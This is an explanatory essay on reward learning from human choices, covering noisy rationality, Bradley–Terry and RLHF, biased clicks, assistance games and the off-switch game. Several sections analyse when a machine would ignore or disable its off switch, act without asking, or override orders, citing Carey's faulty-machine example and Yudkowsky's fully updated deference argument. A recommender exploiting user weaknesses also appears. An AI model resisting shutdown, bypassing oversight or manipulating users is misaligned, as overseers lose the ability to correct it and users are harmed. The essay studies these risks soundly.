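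Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing. Someone who labels posts as clickbait to train a filter is judging that people click on them but don't want to see them, and so has already answered the question about A and B. This may work well as long as programmers and users have similar intuitions. One commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggested that people understand each other by running a kind of simulation on a similar brain, and do worse with people whose brains work unusually. A machine lacks this advantage, so its designers have to supply the assumptions. A choice model expresses some of them as a formula.

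### Perfect optimality

The strongest choice model assumes that people always pick the best option available. If someone picks c* from a set of options C, then

r(c*) ≥ r(c) for every option c in C.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used this assumption in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for finding one. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every action is then equally good. The early algorithms therefore selected a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

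If we assume that people always choose the option with the highest reward, each choice permanently rules out every reward function that disagrees with it, so an algorithm can learn a lot from a few observations. But this model doesn't allow for mistakes. Suppose the reader clicks A 62 times out of 100 and B the other 38. The first click on A requires r(A) ≥ r(B), and the first click on B requires the reverse, so the two rewards must be equal. The algorithm infers that the reader has no preference, and the other 98 clicks change nothing. Later researchers relaxed the inequalities to allow some suboptimal behaviour, but most then moved to a model that includes randomness.

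### Noisy rationality

In the *noisy rationality* model, also called Boltzmann rationality, people can pick any option but are more likely to pick better ones:

P(c) = exp(β × v(c)) / [sum of exp(β × v(c′)) over all options c′]

Here v(c) is the value of option c to the person, and exp is the exponential function, which turns differences in value into ratios of probability. β measures how closely choices follow values. If one of two items is worth 0.5 more than the other, the person picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 62% when β is 1 and 92% when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the model's predicted choices approach perfect optimality.

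Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best reward. Many patterns of choice would fit, and the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least additional information. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known, but psychologists know more than this about people's mistakes.

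The model gives every choice some probability, so inconsistent choices no longer break the algorithm. It can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward function r after each choice c:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The algorithm can also learn how strong a preference is, because someone who picks B 92% of the time must care more about the difference than someone who picks it 62% of the time. If the algorithm assumed that people always choose optimally, it could learn only how they rank the options.

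The model's account of mistakes is false. It assumes that people always make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and that only an option's value can make people favour it. Someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit doesn't fit these assumptions, so the algorithm wrongly infers from the repeated smoking that this person values smoking highly.

Even if the model were true, it would leave some ambiguity. Only differences in value affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every value changes nothing. Doubling β and halving every value also changes nothing. A further ambiguity appears when choices follow one another, as on a commuter's route to work. Give the commuter a bonus for entering a street and take it back when they leave, with an adjustment for any discounting of the future. The commuter will drive exactly as before. In general, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and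 IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out, one can add such a bonus to every state without changing the behaviour:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is the current state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is the discount on the future. Counting the unknowns also reveals the ambiguity. When one reader chooses between two news items, the clicks supply one probability, but the reward function has two unknown values. Researchers remove the extra unknown with a convention, such as setting one option's reward to zero.

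The convention is harmless when it merely picks one of several reward functions that call for the same behaviour, but it can do harm when the unknowns have different practical consequences. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing someone's behaviour also isn't enough to separate their rewards from their beliefs or from how much they discount the future. Someone who doesn't save for a pension may be impatient, may care little about comfort in old age, or may not expect to live that long, and an adviser needs to know which in order to help.

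### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

With only two options, noisy rationality becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This version measures rewards on a scale where β equals 1, so β is left out. RLHF adjusts the reward function to make people's recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The adjustment raises the reward of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and it is larger when the current reward function assigned the choice a low probability.

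The model makes strong predictions. If people prefer A to B 62% of the time and B to C 62% of the time, each gap in reward is 0.5, so they should prefer A to C 73% of the time. But real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and they can depend on which other options are available. When software pools comparisons from many labellers, the model also treats the labellers as one person with one set of rewards, so it counts a real disagreement between two groups as noise.

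For the news reader, the trouble is elsewhere. Suppose that B is worth 1.5 to the reader and A is worth 1.0, but while the reader is scrolling, sensation adds 1.0 to A's pull without adding to its worth. The reader then chooses as if A were worth 2.0. With β = 1,

P(A) = exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(1.5)] ≈ 0.62.

An algorithm that ignores the pull works backwards from this probability:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5.

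It concludes that A is worth 0.5 more than B, when A is really worth 0.5 less.

More data narrows the algorithm's estimate around the wrong value. After ten clicks, six of them on A, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.7, which includes the true value of −0.5. After 100 clicks, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 and excludes the true value. After 10,000 clicks, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.54.

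Checking how well the model fits wouldn't reveal the error. If every item has its own fixed pull, people's clicks follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with value plus pull in place of value. The model could predict every comparison on the site perfectly and still rank the items wrongly.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. In its model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in reward times the person's level of attention, plus a *default*, which is a bias towards one option that is unrelated to reward. For any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. The reader's clicks fit a reward difference of −0.5 with a default of 1.0, a difference of 0.5 with no default, or a difference of −3 with a default of 3.5 equally well. Neither a bigger neural network nor more clicks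 of the same kind can separate these explanations. A prior belief about rewards, as used in Bayesian methods, doesn't help unless it already distinguishes between them.

If researchers assume there are no defaults, a person's choices show which option they prefer but not how strongly, because a weak preference with close attention gives the same odds of choosing that option as a strong preference with little attention.

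Data on choices between the same articles under plain headlines might help. Suppose that plain headlines remove the pull entirely. The reader would then pick A only 38% of the time, and the drop from 62% would measure the effect of the original headlines. But researchers would still have to decide that the choice under plain headlines is the one that reflects the reader's preferences, because some readers may come to the site partly to enjoy lurid headlines.

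### Models with a named bias

Researchers who know of a particular bias can put it into the model and infer the preferences behind it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards that psychologists and economists have studied extensively. In their model, a person multiplies the value of a reward that is d steps away by

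1 / (1 + kd),

where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about $3.44 to $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes their mind on the day.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequences with simulated people looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is *naive*, meaning that she prefers the café but didn't foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her once she was close. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A perfectly optimal agent wouldn't take Alice's path whichever place she preferred, because she would either continue to the café or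 go to another doughnut shop that was closer to the start. If Alice is naive, her path makes sense and shows that she values the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them up close.

The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type of planner are, given the observed paths. In one case, someone chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, because they took a detour to the café that looked like an effort to avoid temptation. A version that didn't model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. When 50 people judged the same paths, 54% also inferred a preference for the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

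The same behaviour often has other good explanations. If there is a closed noodle shop along Beth's route, she may have gone that way because she thought it was open. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the method works as well as it does because Evans and colleagues allowed only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. They don't mean this as a criticism, since their own theorem shows that some restriction is necessary. But an algorithm that models only a fixed list of biases will wrongly classify any other bias as a preference or as noise.

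Some researchers try to avoid fixing the list in advance by learning the planner and the reward function together. One method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of people with unknown biases. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a promising first try. The method still depends on people being close to noisily rational. Otherwise, the algorithm could easily learn the negative of their reward function.

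A system that models people's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and is designed to get a user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that match or fail to match the user's preferences and five tricks, such as cliffhangers, that work on some users more than others. A version given the user's preferences and their weakness to each trick got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. Users finished only 46% of the videos from a recommender that simply chose the one they would like best, but it left them better off.

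Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for AI systems to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. The simulation supports the narrower claim that the goal of completed views caused most of the harm. Every version with that goal made users worse off, even one that started out knowing only their preferences, because that version gradually learned their weaknesses from what they watched. A system with a better goal would still need some model of those weaknesses to find out what users prefer if it could learn only from clicks.

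### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues leave people noisily rational but widen what counts as a choice. Besides picking one of two outputs, people give instructions, correct a robot's arm, scold it and switch it off. To interpret any of these, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done, and what each of those options means for the robot's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call the first ingredient the choice set and the second the *grounding function*, ψ. The formula for noisy rationality then becomes

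P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of ψ(c)).

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the action implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | Picked either one | The chosen behaviour is better |
| Demonstrates a task | Done it in any possible way | The demonstrated way is among the best |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Standing still is better than carrying on |
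| Scolds the robot | Praised it | The behaviour they expected was better |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction | Paths that stay off the rug tend to be better |

The meaning of a choice can depend heavily on what else the person could have chosen. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still, and the formula accounts for this because the choice set includes that instruction. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people prefer. If the carpet is spotless and there is a paved path beside it, people have probably been avoiding the carpet, and a robot should too.

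When all the evidence is in one format, an algorithm can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities, and it can work out which kind to request next. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. Multiplying assumes that errors are independent, so if one bad mood affects several of a person's answers, the algorithm can count its effect as several pieces of evidence.

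The choice set is also easy to get wrong, because nobody observes it. A reader who clicks on A hasn't necessarily rejected B, since they may never have seen B if it was further down the page. Jeon and colleagues warn that an algorithm with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### How to choose between them

A choice model should make the reward function *identifiable*, meaning that if two reward functions would lead a machine to act differently, the data should be enough to distinguish them. A more accurate model may do worse at this than a cruder one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers, and compares two assumptions about such a person.

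One model assumes only that the person gets better with experience, so that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. An algorithm can then learn which option is best by assuming that it is whatever the person chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn how much the options are worth. Someone who settles on thrillers for good may like them slightly or much more than comedies, and the record of their choices would look the same.

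The other assumption is that the person ends up noisily rational. They then keep picking comedies occasionally, and how often they do so shows how close the two genres are in value. An algorithm can count these choices and estimate the values with an average error that shrinks over time. Assuming that people never stop making mistakes gives the algorithm more information, because the assumption also specifies exactly how mistakes depend on value. This additional information is false if the specification is wrong.

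*Computability* often determines which model researchers use. The formula for noisy rationality divides by a sum over every option. A comparison has only two options, but with four possible moves at each step, there are over a million possible ten-step demonstrations and about a trillion twenty-step ones, so researchers have to approximate the sum. Evans and colleagues could calculate their probabilities exactly because their world was a small grid and they tried only a limited set of values for each unknown. The ease of summing over two options helps explain why the Bradley–Terry model is so common in RLHF, where the outputs are long texts and the fitted reward function is a large neural network.

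Neither property helps much if the model is wrong about whether people's errors are random or systematic. Random errors average out. A taxi driver who sometimes misjudges which of two streets is quicker will probably err in both directions, so assuming noisy rationality should let us infer the driver's preferences well enough. In a news feed, publishers write headlines to attract clicks, so readers' errors are mostly in the same direction, and a recommender trained on those clicks will select more items that attract clicks in the same way.

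In that case, a rough estimate of the bias helps more than a larger dataset. The reader's clicks put A ahead by 0.5, so any estimate of the bias toward A above 0.5 puts B ahead, even if it is well below the true value of 1.0. The bias can't be estimated from the clicks, though, and if the estimate is too high, the algorithm will wrongly rank B first for readers who really do prefer A.

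## Deriving an algorithm from the assumption: assistance games and the off switch

A choice model lets an algorithm interpret what a person does, but it doesn't determine how a machine should act while it learns from that person, or how the person should behave towards the machine. An *assistance game* covers both. It is a formal game in which a machine serves a person's reward function, which the person knows and the machine does not. Several of its assumptions about people are false, yet researchers have used it to derive a well-known argument that a machine which is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off.

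### The game and what it assumes

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) designed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fix two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that learned the reward function of someone who wants coffee, and adopted it as its own, would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the robot watches an expert do the task as efficiently as possible. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate.

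In the game, a parameter θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine has only a probability for each value that θ might have. At every step, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose their actions, h for the person and m for the machine. Both then receive the same reward:

R(s, h, m; θ)

The best solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The mathematics assumes that:

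- there is only one person;
- θ never changes;
- the person knows θ;
- the machine knows how θ determines the reward, and how likely each value of θ was at the start;
- both players see the whole state of the world and each other's actions;
- the two can agree on their policies before the game begins.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell said that his team chose "the simplest possible set of assumptions" and that the result is "not an accurate model of the world". He doesn't claim that preferences are fixed, and he suspects that talk of preferences is itself partly a useful fiction. He wanted a related problem on which researchers could make technical progress, and he hoped the insights would transfer to the real one. He wanted the simplified problem to keep the gap in information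 between the person and the machine, which he considers fundamental.

Because the person and the machine share a reward, both do better if the machine learns θ. The designers therefore don't have to add asking or teaching as separate goals.

### Why the person should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive to teach with a small example. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A machine watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

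Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they do the task well, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that they prefer staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the pair is worth only 1.00, but the machine infers that they care about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the machine's. In the best solution, they make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

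An expert's efficient performance is therefore not always the best lesson, even for a machine that expects expert performances. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated grid with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited every area of high reward. The machine that learned from the instructive demonstration had lower *regret*, the value lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. But an algorithm gave the demonstrations in place of a person, so these tests don't show that people teach well.

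Teaching also requires the two players to understand each other. Suppose the machine expects the person to teach, but the person, with a θ of 0.49, isn't thinking about the machine and makes two staples. The machine concludes that θ is below 0.446, which rules out the true value. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that programming both players to follow an agreed plan is "clearly infeasible in reality".

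Solving the game is also hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Its method also drops the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the simulated person still taught, and the machine interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

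### The off switch

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a very small assistance game to show when this reason disappears. The machine can take a proposed action immediately without consulting a person, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

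Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.2 to it being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct.

| What the machine does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

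Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain comes entirely from the information in the person's decision, so waiting would gain nothing if the switch were as likely to be pressed when the action was good as when it was bad.

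Now suppose that the person gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε.

This falls below 4 once ε exceeds one third, and the machine then does better by acting without permission. The paper's example is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

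The threshold depends heavily on how confident the machine is. If it gives the action a 0.99 probability of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Few people are that reliable about anything complicated. An excessively uncertain machine chooses worse actions, so designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the loss from excessive uncertainty grew when the machine had more actions to choose from.

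An incentive to defer also doesn't ensure that the person will stop bad actions. If they approve everything, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, so the machine has no reason to bypass them, but its bad actions still go ahead.

Later versions of the game kept the basic pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised the game to cases where the machine can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person signals a preference and the machine estimates the person's values from the signal. If the person is fully rational, the machine again never disables the switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's values, so the paper warns against building such systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

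### When the machine's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the machine's probabilities are right, given what it has seen. Two papers from 2017 examined what happens when they aren't.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which a person gives a machine a series of orders. The machine can obey each order, or it can infer the person's preferences from all the orders so far and do what seems best given those preferences. With a correct model, a machine that draws inferences does at least as well as one that always obeys. It does better when the person makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying.

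The result changes when the machine's model omits something the person cares about. For example, a delivery robot's model might cover only time and energy and assume that people want to save both. If a person orders a slow, wasteful route because the short one passes a sleeping baby, no reward function in the model makes that order sensible, so the robot treats it as a mistake and takes the short route. In the simulations, machines with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a machine that always obeyed. Machines with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but still ended up with the full advantage. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

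Milli and her co-authors also found a partial safeguard. A machine that uses the reward function best supported by the orders alone, with no prior beliefs, should nearly always obey a person's first order. If it calculates during a trial period that it would often have disobeyed a first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders was enough to improve results. This machine also acts correctly if it misestimates how noisy the person's choices are, whereas the machine that is optimal under a correct model may not.

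Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that no amount of learning helps if the fault is in the code that interprets what the machine learns. In his example, a safe option is worth 1, and a risky option is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine read −50 as +54, so it takes the risky option whatever the person orders. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the machine. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty machine calculates that ignoring it is better.

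If programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe option and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The problem returns if the machine can take a path on which the shutdown order never reaches it. Carey tried rewarding the machine for shutting down, but then a machine without the fault also shut down and did no useful work. Giving the machine a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down worked when avoiding the switch had a slight disadvantage, but failed when avoiding it had a slight benefit.

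Carey chose the 10% figure for illustration, not as an estimate of how often programmers make such errors. But an off switch is for cases where something else has already gone wrong, so it shouldn't rely on the reward function and the starting probabilities being correct. He recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system was feasible but didn't build one.

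### A machine with nothing left to learn

Deferring is useful because the machine learns from the person's decision. But suppose the machine could find out whether the action is good by observing the person for another week, and would lose nothing by waiting. Acting only if the action is good would be worth 8, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 6.8. The machine therefore does best if it disables the switch, observes the person and then decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility in their conclusion as an important limitation, since the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in their game.

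Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure about the colour but not about making paperclips, so its only reason to keep people around is to ask them which colour they like. Once they say "red", it has no further use for them.

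Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch, replied that a machine could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. He said that if the machine ended up with a reward function that still gave people 99.9% of the achievable value, they would probably be much better off than through their own efforts. He added that continuing to observe is also an action, so the machine has a reason to ask permission to do it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

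Yudkowsky answered that the machine can resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain about what people value. It can foresee that it will stop learning once further evidence isn't worth gathering, and will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He also expects this average to be far from what people value under any learning rule people currently know how to write down. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

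Russell's first reply is weaker than it looks, because a machine can become confident in something false even if it never ruled out the truth. A news recommender that wrongly treats clicks as unbiased evidence of what readers prefer will grow surer of the wrong ranking as it sees more clicks, even if its prior allowed for the right one. Its designers could correct its model of how people choose if it let them, but by then it would treat their objections as noise. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that learning about people doesn't by itself make a machine willing to accept correction, but not his stronger claim that the resulting error would destroy everything of value, which depends on how large the error is and how much power the machine has.

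### When the machine knows things that the person does not

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. They know whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine doesn't. The machine has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code, which the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

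| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question concerns modern code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The machine therefore serves this person best by sometimes acting without asking, even though both want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

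Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each has information the other lacks, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the machine runs one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the machine send the person a limited message can also make it defer less often, but if the message conveys everything the machine has seen, the machine can defer every time.

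These examples were built to prove that this can happen, and they don't show how often it would. In every one of these games, bypassing the person also benefits that person. To a real user, though, a machine that correctly skips a question looks the same as one with Carey's sign error. The paper still assumes that the person is rational, that the machine acts only once and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and his co-authors cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the original game's main conclusions depend on this last assumption. In the numerical example with +10 and −20, the machine would stop asking even an error-free person if each question reduced the payoff by more than 4.

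### From small games to Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only on small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the machine can't see. The machine can also place and break blocks, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong one.

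A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the machine's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated person, the best version of PPO built about 7% of the house, and AssistanceZero built 27%.

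Training the assistant requires a simulated person, and a choice model determines how that person acts. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two pursued the goal almost optimally, one of them in a way that approximates noisy rationality. Both predicted real people's actions badly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real people finished 25%. Three models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning built at about the speed of real people and produced the best assistants. The researchers could replace the false account of how people pursue a goal while keeping the framework's assumption that the person's goal is fixed.

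They then compared the resulting assistant with one trained to predict what the person would do and one trained further to copy an expert helper. All three worked with the same simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Simulated person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person | 2.3% | 240 |
| Copies an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

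Real players rated the assistance-game machine 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the machine that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game machine than when they built alone. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. The comparison doesn't include full RLHF, the method Laidlaw and his co-authors hope to replace, which they considered hard to apply to this game. It therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

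The blueprint also makes most of the game's assumptions true. The player has one fixed goal, which is shown on the screen. The houses used for testing came from the same collection as those used for training, so the machine's expectations about them were well founded. The experiment is strong evidence that the game can be solved approximately at a much larger scale, but it hardly tests what happens when people don't know what they want.

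Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. A chatbot that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would know the real task. Someone would still have to write the task descriptions, and the judge could make mistakes. The theory is also incomplete. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) observes that existing algorithms work well in experiments but that no one has proved they learn to play optimally. It studies how two players who learn separately can reach the best joint solution, which would remove the need to agree on policies beforehand. Computing that solution is intractable in general, so the paper's proposals concern narrower classes of games, including communication games.

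### Which lessons need the false assumptions

The advice to treat a person's correction as evidence about the goal depends on very few of the original model's assumptions. It still holds if the person's preferences change, because their latest verdict is evidence about what they want now. It also holds if they make many mistakes. In the example with +10 and −20, they only have to be right more than two thirds of the time. The advice to expect teaching also holds widely as a warning to designers, because anyone who knows that a machine is learning from them may start to act in ways meant to teach it. What the machine should infer from a particular lesson depends on how that person teaches, which can't be derived from the game.

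The guarantee that the machine will leave its off switch alone is fragile, and it tends to weaken as the machine becomes more capable. Such a machine is likely to be more confident, to know more that the person doesn't, and to have more ways of learning without asking. Each of these can make deferring to the person less valuable. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives a machine good reason to consult people, but it is a poor substitute for a shutdown mechanism that works even when the machine's calculations are wrong.

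Deference also depends on ε, the person's error rate. Suppose a recommender asks a reader who is scrolling at midnight whether to show a sensational item, and the reader answers wrongly 62% of the time by their own reflective standards. If the designers set ε to 0, the recommender obeys and shows the item, but if they set it to 0.62, it overrides the reader, at least with the payoffs used above. To choose between these settings, the designers have to decide which of the reader's answers count as mistakes. The assistance game assumes this is already settled by giving the reader a known and fixed θ.

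## Calculating how much harm a wrong assumption does

In the off-switch example, a short calculation showed how false the assumption of a perfect judge can be before the advice to defer changes. Researchers have attempted similar calculations for choice models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a slight error in a model of behaviour can cause a large error in the reward function learned from it. If small errors do little harm, researchers can use the models they have and keep improving them. Otherwise, the whole approach is in doubt, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people choose, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

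### Two models and a measure of distance

The calculation needs two choice models. The true one, g, describes how the person really chooses, and f is the one that the algorithm assumes. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R*, the algorithm observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model:

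f(R_h) = g(R*)

Nobody knows g for real people, but researchers can suppose a particular g, such as one for a person more impatient than f allows, and calculate how far R_h ends up from R*. The calculation uses unlimited data, so a small sample can't explain any difference.

They also need a way to measure "how far", and subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what a machine should do. A reward function that puts A ahead of B by 0.001 is also numerically very close to one that puts B ahead by 0.001, yet the two lead to opposite actions.

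Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions with a metric called STARC. It first removes differences that never affect which policy is better, such as the bonus that the commuter gets for entering a street and loses on leaving it. It then scales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank all policies in opposite orders.

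This distance limits the regret. Suppose a machine switches from one policy to another that R_h rates at least as highly. Then

true value lost ≤ U × (best possible value − worst possible value) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. A small enough distance therefore guarantees a small loss, although U may be large. Skalse and Abate also have a bound in the other direction, so a large distance means that some switch of this kind would be costly.

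They call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold (ε is now a distance, not a person's error rate):

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition matters most because it keeps the learned reward function close to the true one. The second requires the algorithm to do equally well when its model is right, which excludes cases where g happens to avoid the blind spots of f. The third ensures the algorithm never encounters behaviour that is impossible under its model. This is a worst-case standard, so a single pair of reward functions that breaks the first condition is enough to fail it.

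### Errors that do no harm

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless. Suppose someone's choices follow their values closely, with a β of 5, and they value one option 0.5 more than another. An algorithm that assumes a β of 1 infers a difference of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. It multiplies every other difference by five too, so it still ranks all policies correctly.

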